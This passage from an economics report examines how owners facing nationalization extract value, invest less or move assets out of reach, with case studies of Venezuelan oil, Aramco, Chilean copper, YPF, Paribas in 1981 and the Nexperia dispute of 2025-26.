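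A threat of seizure can produce similar behavior without guaranteed debt. Owners who face a 20 percent chance of losing everything would accept $1 in cash today for an asset worth $1.25. If the chance is 90 percent, they would accept $1 for an asset worth $10. If the chance of seizure is p, there is no compensation, and paying the money out costs nothing, they would destroy up to p/(1 − p) dollars of the company's value for each dollar they extract. Threatened owners would become steadily more destructive as the seizure approached, whereas the owners in Akerlof and Romer's model switch suddenly from good management to looting when M passes V.

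Debt makes the problem worse if it stays with the company after the takeover, as it normally does when a state takes the shares. Lenders will keep lending as long as they expect the state to honor the company's debts rather than repudiate them, much as depositors trusted an insured savings bank. The owners can then pay themselves more than the company's cash, or even its whole value. A surge of borrowing to pay dividends shortly before a takeover would therefore fit looting better than ordinary caution.

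In the economist René Stulz's 2005 account, corporate insiders can take from outside investors, and the people who control the state can take from both. Where outside investors have little protection, they want insiders to keep a large stake in the company, so ownership stays concentrated. Maurin (2023), in *Financing Infrastructure in the Shadow of Expropriation*, discusses a later model of infrastructure projects by Viral Acharya, Cecilia Parlatore and Suresh Sundaresan. In the model, possible misconduct by the operator and possible expropriation by the government reduce how much of a project's income the operator can credibly promise to outside investors.

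Insiders and the state compete for the same money, so a nearer seizure gives insiders a reason to take it first. It probably also gives them a reason to hide it, because clear accounts and visible cash reassure outside investors but also show officials what there is to seize. Col and Errunza find some support for Stulz. A company often becomes better governed when a foreign firm acquires it, but they find that its shareholders are not fully rewarded for the improvement where the state may take the benefits. Stulz's account also suggests that an insider who owns nearly all of a company would divert assets mainly to keep money from the state, since there is little to gain from cheating the other shareholders.

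### Assets that lose value when the state takes them

In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, a state can seize a firm's plant but not its know-how. Opp (2012), in *Expropriation risk and technology*, models a firm that operates in a country with weak courts and can use its technology better than the government could. This advantage protects the firm like a property right, because a government that cannot run the firm well gains little by seizing it. The model predicts that the government will expropriate industries earlier where this advantage is smaller.

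Evidence from oil contracts suggests that a state's skills matter. Using fiscal data on 2,468 agreements, Stroebel and van Benthem found in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* that countries with more expertise in producing oil had contracts that insured them less against swings in the oil price. A contract that steadies the state's income leaves the company with the windfall when prices jump, which is when a capable state has the most reason to seize the field.

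Know-how lowers p by making the company a less attractive target. The owners may also keep it after a seizure. If they could rebuild half its value at a new company elsewhere, that would be like receiving compensation of 50 cents on the dollar, even if the state paid nothing. In the case with no compensation and no excess return, a dollar of such know-how would be worth 90 cents to them if they waited, compared with 80 cents for a dollar of cash. Threatened owners should therefore take out cash before they disturb the technical team.

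But shareholders do not own their engineers. If the staff leave for a rival after a seizure, they and their new employer get the value of what they know, and the old shareholders recover nothing. The protection also fades as the state learns, which gives owners more reason to take value out now than if their advantage would last.

The available evidence suggests that threatened owners put less money into research, even though the state would find the results harder to use than cash. Benavente, Bravo-Ortega and colleagues, in *How Does Expropriation Risk Affect Innovation?*, used nearly two decades of data and found that expropriation risk reduces research spending, research staff and patents. They count corruption as a form of expropriation risk and compare whole countries, so the result may not hold for a single company that fears nationalization.

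## Oil and mining companies before nationalization

Critics have accused foreign oil and mining companies of depleting their deposits or investing too little before nationalization. Owners who expect nationalization have reasons both to speed up extraction and to slow it, so the accusations have to be checked against what each company produced, spent and paid out. These records are most complete for Venezuela.

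### Venezuela before 1976

The Venezuelan state took over the oil industry at the end of 1975, but the foreign companies had reason to worry from 1958. A 1943 law had given them stable terms and led to an equal split of profits with the government. In 1958, after the fall of a dictatorship, the government raised its share to 65 percent by decree and announced that it would grant no more concessions, which are rights to find and produce oil in a given area. *Finders, Keepers?* (Jaakkola, Spiro and van Benthem, 2016) puts the government's share at about 71 percent in 1969 and 90 percent in 1972. Under a 1971 law, the companies' plants and equipment would also pass to the state when their concessions expired.

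*Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"* (Çakır Melek, 2014) uses about fifty years of figures on Venezuela's oil industry, collected by hand, mostly from the mining ministry's yearbooks. Output rose until 1970, while most of what sustains it shrank.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly capital spending | 1958 level | More than 70 percent lower by 1961, then stable until 1975 |
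| Wells drilled in search of new fields | 73 in 1959 | 1 in 1970 |
| All wells drilled | 1971 level | 53 percent lower by 1975 |
| Foreign share of all oil workers | 12 percent in 1957 | About 2 percent at nationalization |
| Foreign share of white-collar oil workers | 25 percent in 1957 | 4 percent at nationalization |

Total employment, which had been fairly stable for most of the 1950s, fell from 1957 until the early 1970s. From the early 1960s, the companies also pumped more oil each year than they added to their reserves. By contrast, the oil industry's capital spending in the rest of the world was stable between 1958 and 1961, and world oil employment was fairly steady throughout the 1960s.

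Çakır Melek thinks the companies expected a takeover, so they produced what they could from existing fields and stopped paying to find new ones. The timing fits only roughly, because drilling and employment began to fall in 1957, slightly before the decree. Capital spending had also been unusually high before it fell, since the industry's net capital stock grew by 14.3 percent a year between 1944 and 1958.

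The companies didn't rush to pump more oil as the takeover approached, either. Output fell from 1970 on, and by 1985 it was 45 percent of its 1970 level. Years of low investment probably explain much of the decline, as Bohn and Deacon's model would predict. Taxes help explain why the companies didn't try harder to keep output up. If the government takes 90 percent of profits, a company keeps only 10 cents of each extra dollar of profit from pumping faster.

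Taxes may also explain the low investment, even if the companies did not fear a takeover. Jaakkola and colleagues model a government that cannot commit itself to future tax rates. It sets low taxes to attract investment, raises them once the companies have sunk their money into wells, and lowers them again when investment dries up. In the high-tax phase, companies invest less because a new well would earn them too little. The ban on new concessions reduced investment even more directly, because the companies could look for new fields only in areas they already held.

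Çakır Melek tested the takeover explanation with a model in which oil companies learn in 1961 that nationalization will begin in 1968. The model accounts for about 80 percent of the path of output per worker between 1961 and 1980, but this is limited evidence of early extraction. In the model, output per worker rises before the takeover mainly because companies employ fewer people to explore for oil. Çakır Melek also set the loss of foreign workers to match the real figures, so the model did not predict it. Real companies in 1961 did not know when a takeover would happen.

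The model is more useful for estimating how much the long warning cost Venezuela. In the model, the industry's profits settle at 35 percent of their original level after an expected nationalization and 43 percent after a sudden one.

The companies may also have taken the oil that was easiest to extract. Drilling in known fields increased markedly after nationalization but output did not, as one would expect if only difficult oil remained. Çakır Melek notes that wells may instead have become less productive while they were shut down. The loss of experienced foreign engineers could have had the same effect.

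The companies clearly ran down Venezuela's oil reserves, but it is unclear how much of this was due to fear of a takeover rather than to higher taxes. The two explanations overlap, because raising taxes to 90 percent comes close to gradual expropriation. Venezuela paid the largest companies only about 20 percent of the market value of their assets. The law capped compensation at the net value of properties, plants and equipment, so the companies apparently received nothing for the oil they had left in the ground.

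### Saudi Arabia and Johany's thesis

Aramco pumped almost all of Saudi Arabia's oil and belonged to four American companies: Exxon, Texaco, Mobil and Standard Oil of California, now Chevron. The four companies had plenty of warning that they might lose Aramco. Algeria, Libya and Iraq nationalized foreign oil concessions in 1971 and 1972. In 1973 King Faisal threatened to nationalize Aramco's operations if the United States did not change its policy toward Israel, according to Senate testimony described in JTA's *Testimony Shows Aramco Officials Carried out Faisal's Order* (1974). The Saudi nationalization began in 1974 and ended in 1980, according to Mahdavi (2014).

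In the years when these threats appeared, Aramco's output rose from 3.5 million barrels a day in 1970 to 8.2 million in September 1973, and the company was aiming for 11 million the next year, according to Time's *Oil*. Then war broke out in the Middle East, Arab governments ordered production cuts, and Aramco complied.

In the thesis *OPEC is not a cartel*, the economist Ali Johany argued that oil companies in this period had less and less reason to save oil for later. The companies were increasingly unsure that they would keep their oil, so they discounted future revenue more heavily than the host governments, which expected to own the oil for good. A barrel left in the ground was therefore worth much less to the companies, and they would produce more than a secure owner, as in Long's model. Once governments controlled production, they had reason to pump less, and the price rose.

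Johany developed the argument in a 1979 article, *OPEC and the price of oil*. During the 1973 oil embargo, governments in effect nationalized the oil and reduced the companies to contractors. Johany concluded that the price would have risen even if each member of OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, had set its own output and price. He also argued that consuming countries could lower the price by making OPEC members' foreign investments more secure. A government would then pump faster, like the owner with a safe foreign account in the two-period example.

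The main rival explanation for Aramco's surge is demand. In *The Implications of Saudi Arabian Oil Declining*, the energy banker Simmons (2004) points out that American output peaked unexpectedly in 1970 and then fell fast, so Saudi Arabia had to fill the gap. He says Saudi output had grown only from 2.5 million to 3 million barrels a day between 1965 and 1970. The threat of nationalization and the shortage of American oil both grew after 1970, so the timing of the surge fits either explanation.

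The later jump in prices does not settle whether the companies had been pumping faster than a secure owner would. The oil economist Morris Adelman had already argued in 1972 that producing governments gained power by threatening to stop production together. If he was right, the governments could have forced up the price even if the companies had been pumping at a secure owner's pace.

Fear of losing the fields does not seem to have been Aramco's main motive. The company was planning to expand, and a threat of seizure normally discourages spending on new capacity. Faster pumping also could have extracted only a small part of the oil before a seizure. At 11 million barrels a day, Aramco would have produced about 4 billion barrels a year, less than 2 percent of the 260 billion barrels that Saudi Arabia reported as reserves in 2004. Simmons doubts that figure, but even half of it would have lasted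 more than 30 years at that rate.

Aramco's owners also expected to keep a role in Saudi Arabia. Mel Lafrenz, the company's director of management development, told Time that it had aimed "to stay here as long as we could". During the embargo, Aramco cut production by more than the government asked, to show its loyalty. Time reported in 1979 that the state had acquired 60 percent of the company's facilities, and that Aramco expected to run them for a fee after a full takeover. Experts estimated that it was still paying its four shareholders $800 million to $900 million a year. Owners who expected such an arrangement stood to lose money if they angered the government by draining its fields.

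Comparing Saudi Arabia with Venezuela also counts against a simple version of Johany's thesis. Exxon and Mobil operated in both countries and faced a threat of seizure in both, but output fell in Venezuela while it rose sharply in Saudi Arabia, so the threat cannot explain the difference by itself. The Saudi government also did not cut output back to the earlier level once it gained control. Aramco was producing about 9.5 million barrels a day in 1979, more than in September 1973. Johany could reply that private owners would have produced still more, since they had planned to reach 11 million by 1974.

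The thesis can also explain high output under either kind of owner. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later applied the same reasoning to the Saudi princes, arguing that they pumped quickly because they feared losing power. Without an independent measure of how insecure each owner felt, it is hard to say what pattern of output would contradict the thesis.

#### Did fast pumping damage the fields?

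Pumping too fast can lower the pressure in an oil field and draw water toward the wells, so if Aramco had done this for quick income, the fields might show lasting damage. A Senate committee investigated Saudi production behind closed doors in 1974, GAO reported on it in 1978, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published a staff report, *The future of Saudi Arabian oil production*, in 1979. Simmons later said that these findings had been covered up. Lynch (2006) replies in *Crop Circles in the Desert* that the *New York Times* wrote about the closed inquiry in 1979, a trade weekly published a summary, and public libraries held the reports.

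We can't tell from publicity whether Aramco damaged the fields. Simmons says engineers raised the possibility of overproduction in papers from the early 1970s and drew attention to water entering the fields. But he also says engineers were writing about water in one major field, Abqaiq, in 1961, well before any of the threats. Some water is also normal in an old field. Lynch discusses a report that water made up 30 percent of the liquid from Ghawar, the largest Saudi field, and compares it with an estimated world average of 75 percent.

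Ghawar kept producing on a huge scale for decades. Almost forty years after the nationalization, Aramco disclosed that the field could produce at most 3.8 million barrels a day, according to Bloomberg's *The Biggest Saudi Oil Field Is Fading Faster Than Anyone Guessed*. That was far below the 5 million that outsiders had assumed, but if its owners had ruined the field in the early 1970s, it would probably have produced much less. Some wells may still have been damaged, but overall, Aramco's surge in output looks more like a response to demand than an attempt to empty the fields before the state took them.

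### Chilean copper before 1971

Chilean politicians began debating whether to nationalize the large American-owned copper mines in the early 1950s. Salvador Allende promised full nationalization, with payment to the owners, when he ran for president in 1964. He lost to Eduardo Frei, who preferred to buy shares in the mines. Kennecott sold the state 51 percent of its mine, El Teniente, in 1967. According to Time's *Chile* (1969), Anaconda at first refused to sell any part of its Chuquicamata and El Salvador mines. The company agreed in 1969 to sell 51 percent of both. Allende won the presidency the next year, and in July 1971 Congress unanimously approved a constitutional amendment that nationalized the mines.

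*Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards 2025) reports that output at the three mines rose steadily from 1955 until 1970. Taxes gave the companies a strong reason to produce more. Under a 1955 law, they paid 75 percent on their profits if output was below a set level, and the rate fell gradually to 50 percent as output rose to twice that level. The price of copper also rose by about half between 1964 and 1969. Edwards attributes a jump in profits in 1970 to strong prices.

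The companies were also expanding the mines. Kennecott lent $80 million to the joint company that owned El Teniente for a major expansion, and Anaconda promised to raise its production to a billion pounds a year. Owners who are running down a mine would normally avoid such commitments. But Kennecott had limited its own risk by selling half the mine while keeping control of its management, and American government insurance covered about $85 million of what Chile owed it. Its strategy resembles selling shares before a takeover more than running down the mine.

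Chilean officials accused the companies of mining the richest ore and neglecting preparatory work, such as removing the waste rock that covers ore to be mined in later years. Either practice would raise current profits and leave the next owner with higher costs. Total output could keep rising in the meantime, so the output figures cannot disprove the accusation.

But mining the richest ore first is not necessarily a sign of early extraction. Rich ore yields more copper per ton mined and processed, so an owner who wants income soon has reason to start with it even without a threat of nationalization. The best evidence would come from comparing the ore the companies mined and the waste they removed with their plans from before the threat grew. The charge of early extraction would be much stronger if they had abandoned those plans as Allende's chances improved, and prices or new equipment did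 not explain the change.

The official valuation of the mines is poor evidence on this question because the government would save money by finding faults. The amendment required Chile's chief auditor to deduct the value of equipment in poor condition, and allowed the president to deduct more if the mines had not used the companies' loans productively. The government also deducted "excessive profits" going back to 1955, and concluded that the three mines' former owners owed Chile about $388 million. Edwards found inconsistencies in these calculations and argues that correcting them would have left the companies with some compensation.

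Anaconda and Kennecott rejected the government's approach to compensation and sued in Chile and abroad. One of the most disputed points was a revaluation of the El Teniente mine that both sides had accepted when Kennecott sold half of it. The auditor reversed the revaluation, cutting the mine's book value by $198 million. This dispute was about accounting, so a win for Kennecott would not have shown whether it had mined the ore responsibly.

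The two companies had also trained Chileans to run the mines. According to the journalist Norman Gall, many people expected the companies' experienced Chilean engineers and geologists to take over if the state nationalized the industry. In Venezuela, by contrast, foreigners had held most of the important technical and managerial jobs. The expansion loans and trained staff make it unlikely that the companies had a general policy of running the mines down. The narrower charge about rich ore and neglected preparation remains unproven.

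### YPF before 2012

The Spanish oil company Repsol had controlled YPF, Argentina's second-largest company, since 1999. On April 16, 2012, the Argentine government took charge of YPF, and on May 3 parliament approved the expropriation of 51 percent of its shares, all from Repsol. Investors seem to have become seriously worried only a few months before the takeover. According to IESE Business School, YPF's share price fell from $40 in January to just over $24 at the time of the takeover, then another 29 percent the next day. That drop suggests that many investors had still hoped the government would hold back or take less.

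YPF's large dividends began well before this. In 2008 the Petersen group, owned by Argentina's Eskenazi family, bought 14.9 percent of YPF with loans from banks and from Repsol. According to MercoPress (2012), Repsol and the family agreed that YPF would pay out 90 percent of its profits each year, and Petersen used its dividends to repay the loans. Petersen borrowed again in 2011 to buy another 10 percent. In its lawsuit against Argentina, Petersen Energía (2015) also said that it was to repay the loans, with interest, out of dividends.

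In 2011 YPF paid $1.293 billion in dividends on sales of $13.173 billion, according to *Valoración de una expropiación*, a study of the company's valuation. With the shareholdings of April 2012, Repsol would receive about $743 million of a payment that size, Petersen $329 million and public shareholders $221 million. These were ordinary dividends rather than tunneling, but they left YPF with less money for drilling.

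The Transnational Institute (2025), a campaigning research institute, calls this asset stripping. It accuses Repsol and Petersen of draining YPF through massive dividends and of moving assets to their parent companies. It sees the expropriation as a response to this conduct and to Repsol's failure to invest. The Argentine government said it wanted state control to make the country self-sufficient in energy.

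YPF's exploration and production did decline, and falling reserves became part of the case against Repsol. But Repsol and some market analysts blamed government controls, including those on exports. If such controls make new wells unprofitable, a company has good reason to pay out money it would otherwise spend on drilling. Repsol was also still exploring. Months before the expropriation, it found enormous reserves of shale oil and gas (Bonnefoy 2016, *Argentina*). The find may have made YPF more attractive to the government.

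The purchase loans explain the dividends better than a fear of seizure does. The owners agreed on the payout rule four years before the takeover to bring in a partner with close ties to the president. If Repsol had thought a seizure was near, it probably would not have lent Petersen money whose repayment depended on future dividends. MercoPress reported that after the takeover, Petersen missed a $400 million payment to its banks, and Repsol had to rely on the 6 percent of YPF it held as security.

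Petersen's purchase of more shares in 2011 is weaker evidence that nobody expected a takeover. It had borrowed almost all the money for its first stake, so its lenders bore much of the risk. The banks' decision to lend again is stronger evidence, because they would have had little reason to finance the purchase if they had expected the dividends to stop within a year.

Repsol may still have wanted high dividends partly because Argentina had a long history of expropriation. A company that faces a constant risk of seizure can pay out more every year, even if it has no idea when a seizure will come. Statements the parties made after the takeover don't help much in judging this, because the parties had money at stake. Sills and Voreacos reported on a possible dispute over whether Repsol had to pay the Eskenazi family after losing control. It could help the family to argue that a takeover had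 been foreseeable, and Repsol to argue that the contract did not make it an insurer against one. The dividends may have weakened YPF, but there is little evidence that the owners raised them because they saw this takeover coming.

### What the cases share, and what they cannot show

There is no good evidence of a last-minute rush to take value out in any of the four cases. Venezuelan output fell in the final years, Aramco cut production when the Saudi government told it to, the Chilean mines were expanding, and YPF's payout rule dated from 2008. If the threat of nationalization changed the owners' behavior, it probably did so gradually, as in Venezuela, where exploration stayed low for more than fifteen years.

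The companies' assets also became more valuable before each takeover, because of higher oil or copper prices or, at YPF, the shale discovery. This fits Duncan's finding about price booms, but companies ordinarily produce more when prices are high, even if they don't expect a takeover.

Increased extraction may even lead a government to nationalize. Çakır Melek suggests that the Venezuelan government may have seen rising output as looting and become more willing to nationalize as a result. If so, companies that pumped more because they feared nationalization could have helped to cause it. The order of events alone is not enough to tell whether this happened, whether the government would have acted anyway, or whether the companies pumped more because demand was high.

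The four cases also leave out threatened companies that kept their property. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, studied all the major oil companies' assets that started production between 1974 and 1999, whether or not a government later took them. They found delays where property rights were weak, and suggest that these may have been a form of protection. If much of a project's investment and tax revenue is still to come, a government that seizes it early has more to lose.

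## Companies that moved ownership, technology or people ahead of the state

Oil and mining companies cannot move their deposits abroad, but banks and technology companies have more options because much of their value lies in foreign subsidiaries, contracts, patents and the knowledge of their staff. In 1981 the French bank Paribas lost control of two foreign subsidiaries to friendly investors a few months before the state took over the rest. In 2025 the Dutch state stepped in first at the chipmaker Nexperia, because it feared that the company's Chinese owner was moving technology and production to China.

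### Paribas and its foreign subsidiaries

Paribas was France's largest investment bank, with interests in more than 40 countries. According to *Compagnie Financiere de Paribas*, a history of the company, its board feared in the late 1970s that a left-wing government would come to power and nationalize the bank. Paribas set up ventures in Spain, Italy, West Germany and England as part of an effort to get as much capital as possible out of French jurisdiction. The conservatives stayed in office, and the threat receded until the Socialists won the elections of May and June 1981.

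The chairman, Pierre Moussa, had friends among the new ministers and tried to negotiate, expecting a compromise. According to *An unacceptable face* (White, 1981), he proposed to the finance minister, Jacques Delors, that the state nationalize Paribas at home but leave its foreign business in private hands. Under the proposal as reported in *Paribas, France's Largest Bank, Rocked by Asset Stripping Scandal* (Brooks, 1981), the state would have held 20 percent of a new international company. But the bill that the government presented on September 17 covered the whole group, and promised only to sell the international holdings later.

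Moussa had apparently prepared for this. Brooks describes the transaction in three steps:

1. Moussa transferred almost $200 million of the group's foreign assets from the French parent company to its Swiss bank, Paribas Suisse. The Swiss bank had received one of Paribas's holdings, a minority stake in Power Corporation of Canada, as early as May.
2. He moved the ownership of Paribas Suisse itself from the parent to other subsidiaries.
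3. In October a Swiss finance company called Pargesa offered $420 million for Paribas Suisse. Its backers included Power Corporation and the New York investment bank A.G. Becker, in which Paribas held more than 20 percent.

Delors forced Moussa to announce that Paribas opposed the bid. But the parent no longer held the shares directly, so its opposition didn't stop Pargesa from buying 60 percent of the bank. Paribas also lost control of Cobepa, a holding company for its industrial investments in Belgium, after a bid in Brussels. A 1984 report by the French Senate dates both losses to October 1981. It puts Paribas's remaining stake in the Swiss bank at 47.5 percent in February 1982, which is also less than a majority but doesn't fit Brooks's figure unless some shares changed hands again.

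Paribas was much more clearly trying to avoid nationalization than the oil and mining companies were. Moussa had openly asked for the foreign business to be separated, he moved the shares before the bid, and the bidders were business partners of Paribas. The French national library's catalog entry, *Documents sur Pargesa Holding SA*, describes Pargesa as a company created to take in Paribas's Belgian and Swiss assets, though it gives the year as 1982. White reports that when the Treasury summoned Moussa to explain the bids, he distanced himself from them and promised to stop them. His denials are weaker evidence, because the account comes from officials, who had reason to say that he had deceived them.

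#### How the government responded

Paribas's board disowned Moussa, who resigned on October 21. Three board members ran other companies that the government was about to nationalize, so they had to consider their own relations with it. White says the government then took drastic action, close to sequestration, to stop the rest of the group from leaving in the same way.

On December 10, Communist senators called for a commission of inquiry in *Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une commission d'enquête* (Dumont, Beaudeau and colleagues, 1981). They wanted the commission to propose ways to cancel the transactions' effects and to give trade unions new powers to prevent similar ones. They also accused right-wing parties of using parliamentary procedure to give companies time for such schemes. Opponents had in fact held up the bill with more than 1,000 amendments. But the bid for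 the Swiss bank came within about six weeks of the bill's presentation, and some preparation came even earlier, so a faster debate might not have stopped it.

According to Brooks, the government could not find anything illegal in the separation of the Swiss bank. In November it charged Moussa and three senior employees with currency violations and with defrauding a client in a gold-smuggling affair. Customs officers had started that investigation a year earlier, under the previous government, when they found records of 450 illegal Swiss accounts that the bank had opened for clients. But such cases normally ended with a fine, and French business and media sources attributed the prosecution to anger over the Swiss sale. A court acquitted Moussa in 1984 and convicted three of the bank's officers.

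Taking value out early can therefore harm the managers personally, even if the transaction itself is legal. A manager who owns few shares in the company may have much more to lose from a prosecution than to gain from saving a subsidiary.

#### Whether the move worked

The sale worked at first. When the state took over Paribas in February 1982, it did not get control of the Swiss bank or Cobepa, as the State Archives of Belgium's *Archives de la Banque de Paris et des Pays-Bas* confirms. It did get Paribas's Belgian commercial bank, which had stayed in the group.

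But the separation did not last. In the same month, the nationalized group and Pargesa agreed to manage the Swiss bank together as equals, so that it could keep the Paribas name and remain part of the international network. In May 1984 Pargesa sold Paribas another 22.5 percent of the bank, which raised Paribas's stake to 70 percent, but the two sides kept the principle of equal management. Paribas also remained the largest shareholder in Cobepa, with 37 percent, and one of its senior executives chaired the company. By then the state-owned group had bought all of A.G. Becker, one of the firms behind Pargesa's bid. France returned Paribas to private owners in 1987.

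It is less clear whether the sale saved the old shareholders any money. If Pargesa paid full value for the shares, the subsidiaries that sold them lost no value, and the state acquired the proceeds along with the rest of the group. If Pargesa paid too little, its investors gained at the state's expense, but Paribas's ordinary shareholders shared in that gain only if they also had an interest in Pargesa. The same uncertainty applies to the $200 million of assets that went to the Swiss bank beforehand, because the parent may have received something in return.

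However, the state clearly lost control. According to White, Moussa regarded the foreign business as his own achievement, and the sale kept part of that business independent for a time. The sale resembles a manager's effort to preserve an organization at least as much as an owner's effort to get money out.

#### Whether the foreign business needed protecting

Moussa had an ordinary business argument for separating the foreign operations. He told Delors that Saudi Arabia and Brazil would be hostile to a state-owned Paribas, and that an American oil company could cancel an important contract if the state took the bank. Multinational Monitor (1981) reported that two partners, Warburg in Britain and Sun Hung Kai in Hong Kong, had announced they would leave unless the government found a more reasonable solution. These threats were serious because the foreign business produced more than 70 percent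 of the group's profit in 1981.

If the clients and partners had left on nationalization, much of this business would have disappeared, like the managerial services in Eaton and Gersovitz's model. Selling it first would then have saved value that the state could not have kept.

The French Senate's report found that Paribas had kept most of its foreign relationships and had opened four branches and six offices abroad since the start of 1982. Warburg ended some of its cross-shareholdings with Paribas in 1983 but said it would maintain their traditional relations. Sun Hung Kai kept Paribas as a shareholder.

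The same law nationalized Suez, the other large French financial group. Its international bank, Indosuez, remained wholly owned by the group and had a presence in sixty countries. In 1982 it opened four branches, five subsidiaries and six offices. Malaysia did not allow banks owned by foreign states, so Indosuez had to turn its branch there into an affiliate and keep only 30 percent. The Senate report mentions no comparable loss elsewhere and concludes that nationalization had not damaged the foreign business of either group.

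That conclusion is fairly credible because the report is otherwise critical of nationalization. It suggests that the Swiss bank could have survived under state ownership, and that Moussa overestimated how much value nationalization would destroy. It doesn't prove that his warnings were insincere, since the new managers of both groups worked hard to reassure foreign clients, perhaps because they took such warnings seriously.

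### Nexperia and the fear of transfers to China

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, grew out of the semiconductor division of the Dutch electronics company Philips. Wingtech, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion). On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government intervened under the Goods Availability Act. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) attributes the intervention to concerns about governance and risks to Europe's security of supply. These concerns stemmed from a fear that Nexperia's technology and production capacity would move to its Chinese parent group.

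The Dutch government acted on Nexperia because it feared a transfer, and it had not announced any plan to nationalize the company. Usually the state's threat comes first, as with Paribas, which moved its subsidiaries because the government had threatened to take them.

The Dutch state did not take ownership of Nexperia either. It suspended its order in November 2025, but in a separate case brought by Nexperia's own managers, a court has kept the company's owner, Wingtech, from exercising control. This makes Nexperia hard to classify even under Tomz and Wright's broad definition of expropriation.

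#### What the courts decided

Senior European executives at Nexperia accused Zhang Xuezheng, its chief executive and the founder of Wingtech, of mismanagement. In October 2025 the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes within companies, suspended Zhang and put the votes attached to nearly all of Wingtech's Nexperia shares under independent administration.

The court left a single share with Yuching Holding, the Wingtech subsidiary that holds the stake in Nexperia, so Yuching could no longer direct the company. It could still attend Nexperia's general meeting and keep its access to shareholder information, according to Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website.

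On February 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation and upheld Zhang's suspension, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia* (2026). In a statement the same day, Nexperia (2026) said the court had found valid reasons to doubt that the company was properly managed under its previous leadership, and that some of Wingtech's actions since October 2025 also gave reason for doubt. The investigation would take several months.

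Valid reasons for doubt justify an investigation, but they don't establish that Zhang transferred technology to China. The court also didn't endorse the government's intervention. Rechtspraak says the minister's order played no role in the decision, which depended on whether the investigation and the other measures served the interests of Nexperia and its business.

Wingtech said it was "profoundly disappointed and strongly dissatisfied" with the ruling (China Daily, 2026) and promised to use every legal means to regain full control.

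#### Two accounts of the split

The European and Chinese parts of the company have since largely separated, and each side blames the other. Nexperia's complaints include unauthorized bank accounts, misleading communications and the misuse of corporate seals, the stamps that Chinese companies use to make documents binding. In November 2026 it announced a $2 billion lawsuit in Amsterdam against Wingtech, Zhang and two Nexperia companies in China. It alleges that they broke internal agreements and built a separate supply chain in China, which disrupted Nexperia's operations and competed with it directly.

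Wingtech dismissed both the allegations and the damages claimed as one-sided assertions, and accused the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). It also said it had not yet formally received the lawsuit.

Wingtech blames the European side for the split. Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) reports Wingtech's complaint that the Dutch company stopped supplying the Chinese operations with wafers, the thin discs used to make chips. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan, in southern China, for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control. The Dongguan court then froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets of Nexperia and its equipment company, ITEC, along with stakes in Chinese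 subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026).

A separate supply chain could be the transfer that the Dutch government feared, or it could be a reaction to the intervention, since a Chinese factory that stops receiving wafers from Europe has to buy them elsewhere or close. The Chinese companies' actions after September 2025 are therefore poor evidence of what Zhang intended before then.

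Even if a transfer were proven, it would not necessarily be early extraction. A parent company may move production home because costs are lower there or its other factories are nearby. Still, the dispute shows that a government may treat an ordinary reorganization as an attempt to escape its control, particularly when the technology is important and the owner is foreign.

#### The position in November 2026

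On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber imposed further temporary measures on Wingtech, which must not obstruct Nexperia's business, must withdraw the claims it filed in China in May, and must not enforce a new Chinese order preserving assets. Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. Another Dutch ruling protects Nexperia's intellectual property in the European Union, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

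Wingtech plans to appeal the measures of November 11 and says they have no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The company has also raised the possibility of a claim under an investment treaty.

The court-appointed officials plan to find out whether investors want to buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) says the officials deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest. Wingtech's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 fell 93 percent from a year earlier, and its share price has fallen more than 70 percent this year.

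The intervention has kept Nexperia's European management in charge, but the company has still split. Dutch judges can decide who votes Nexperia's shares and threaten Wingtech with penalties. They have much less power over factories, staff and bank accounts in China, where Wingtech can turn to Chinese courts. France had a similar problem in 1981, when Delors could pressure Moussa in Paris but could not stop a Swiss company from buying shares in a Swiss bank.

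### Speed and the need for a buyer

Changes in legal ownership were much faster than changes in where people worked or where a company made its products.

| Move | Time | Needed an outside buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Paribas transfers assets and shares between its own companies | Between May and October 1981 | No |
| Pargesa gains control of Paribas Suisse | Within October 1981 | Yes |
| Dutch authorities remove Wingtech's control of Nexperia | Order on September 30, 2025; Zhang suspended in October | No |
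| Nexperia's operations split between Europe and China | More than a year, still in dispute | No, but it needed staff, factories and suppliers |
| Sale of a stake in Nexperia | Officials still gauging interest in November 2026 | Yes |

A transfer within a corporate group can take as little as a day because the same managers control both sides. But it gives little protection by itself. If a parent company moves shares to a subsidiary and the state then takes the parent, the state indirectly acquires the shares through the subsidiary. Paribas's internal transfers mattered because they let a later sale go through despite the parent's official objection. An internal transfer may also put an asset under another country's courts, which can delay the state even if it eventually wins.

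An owner who wants to move an asset outside the group needs a buyer who can pay and is willing to annoy the government. Pargesa could act within weeks because its backers already knew Paribas and had probably discussed the purchase in advance. A stranger would want time to examine the bank's loans, and a discount for the risk that the government would try to reverse the sale. The buyer must also be willing to keep the asset. Pargesa was friendly to Paribas's old management, but it soon made an agreement with the new management too.

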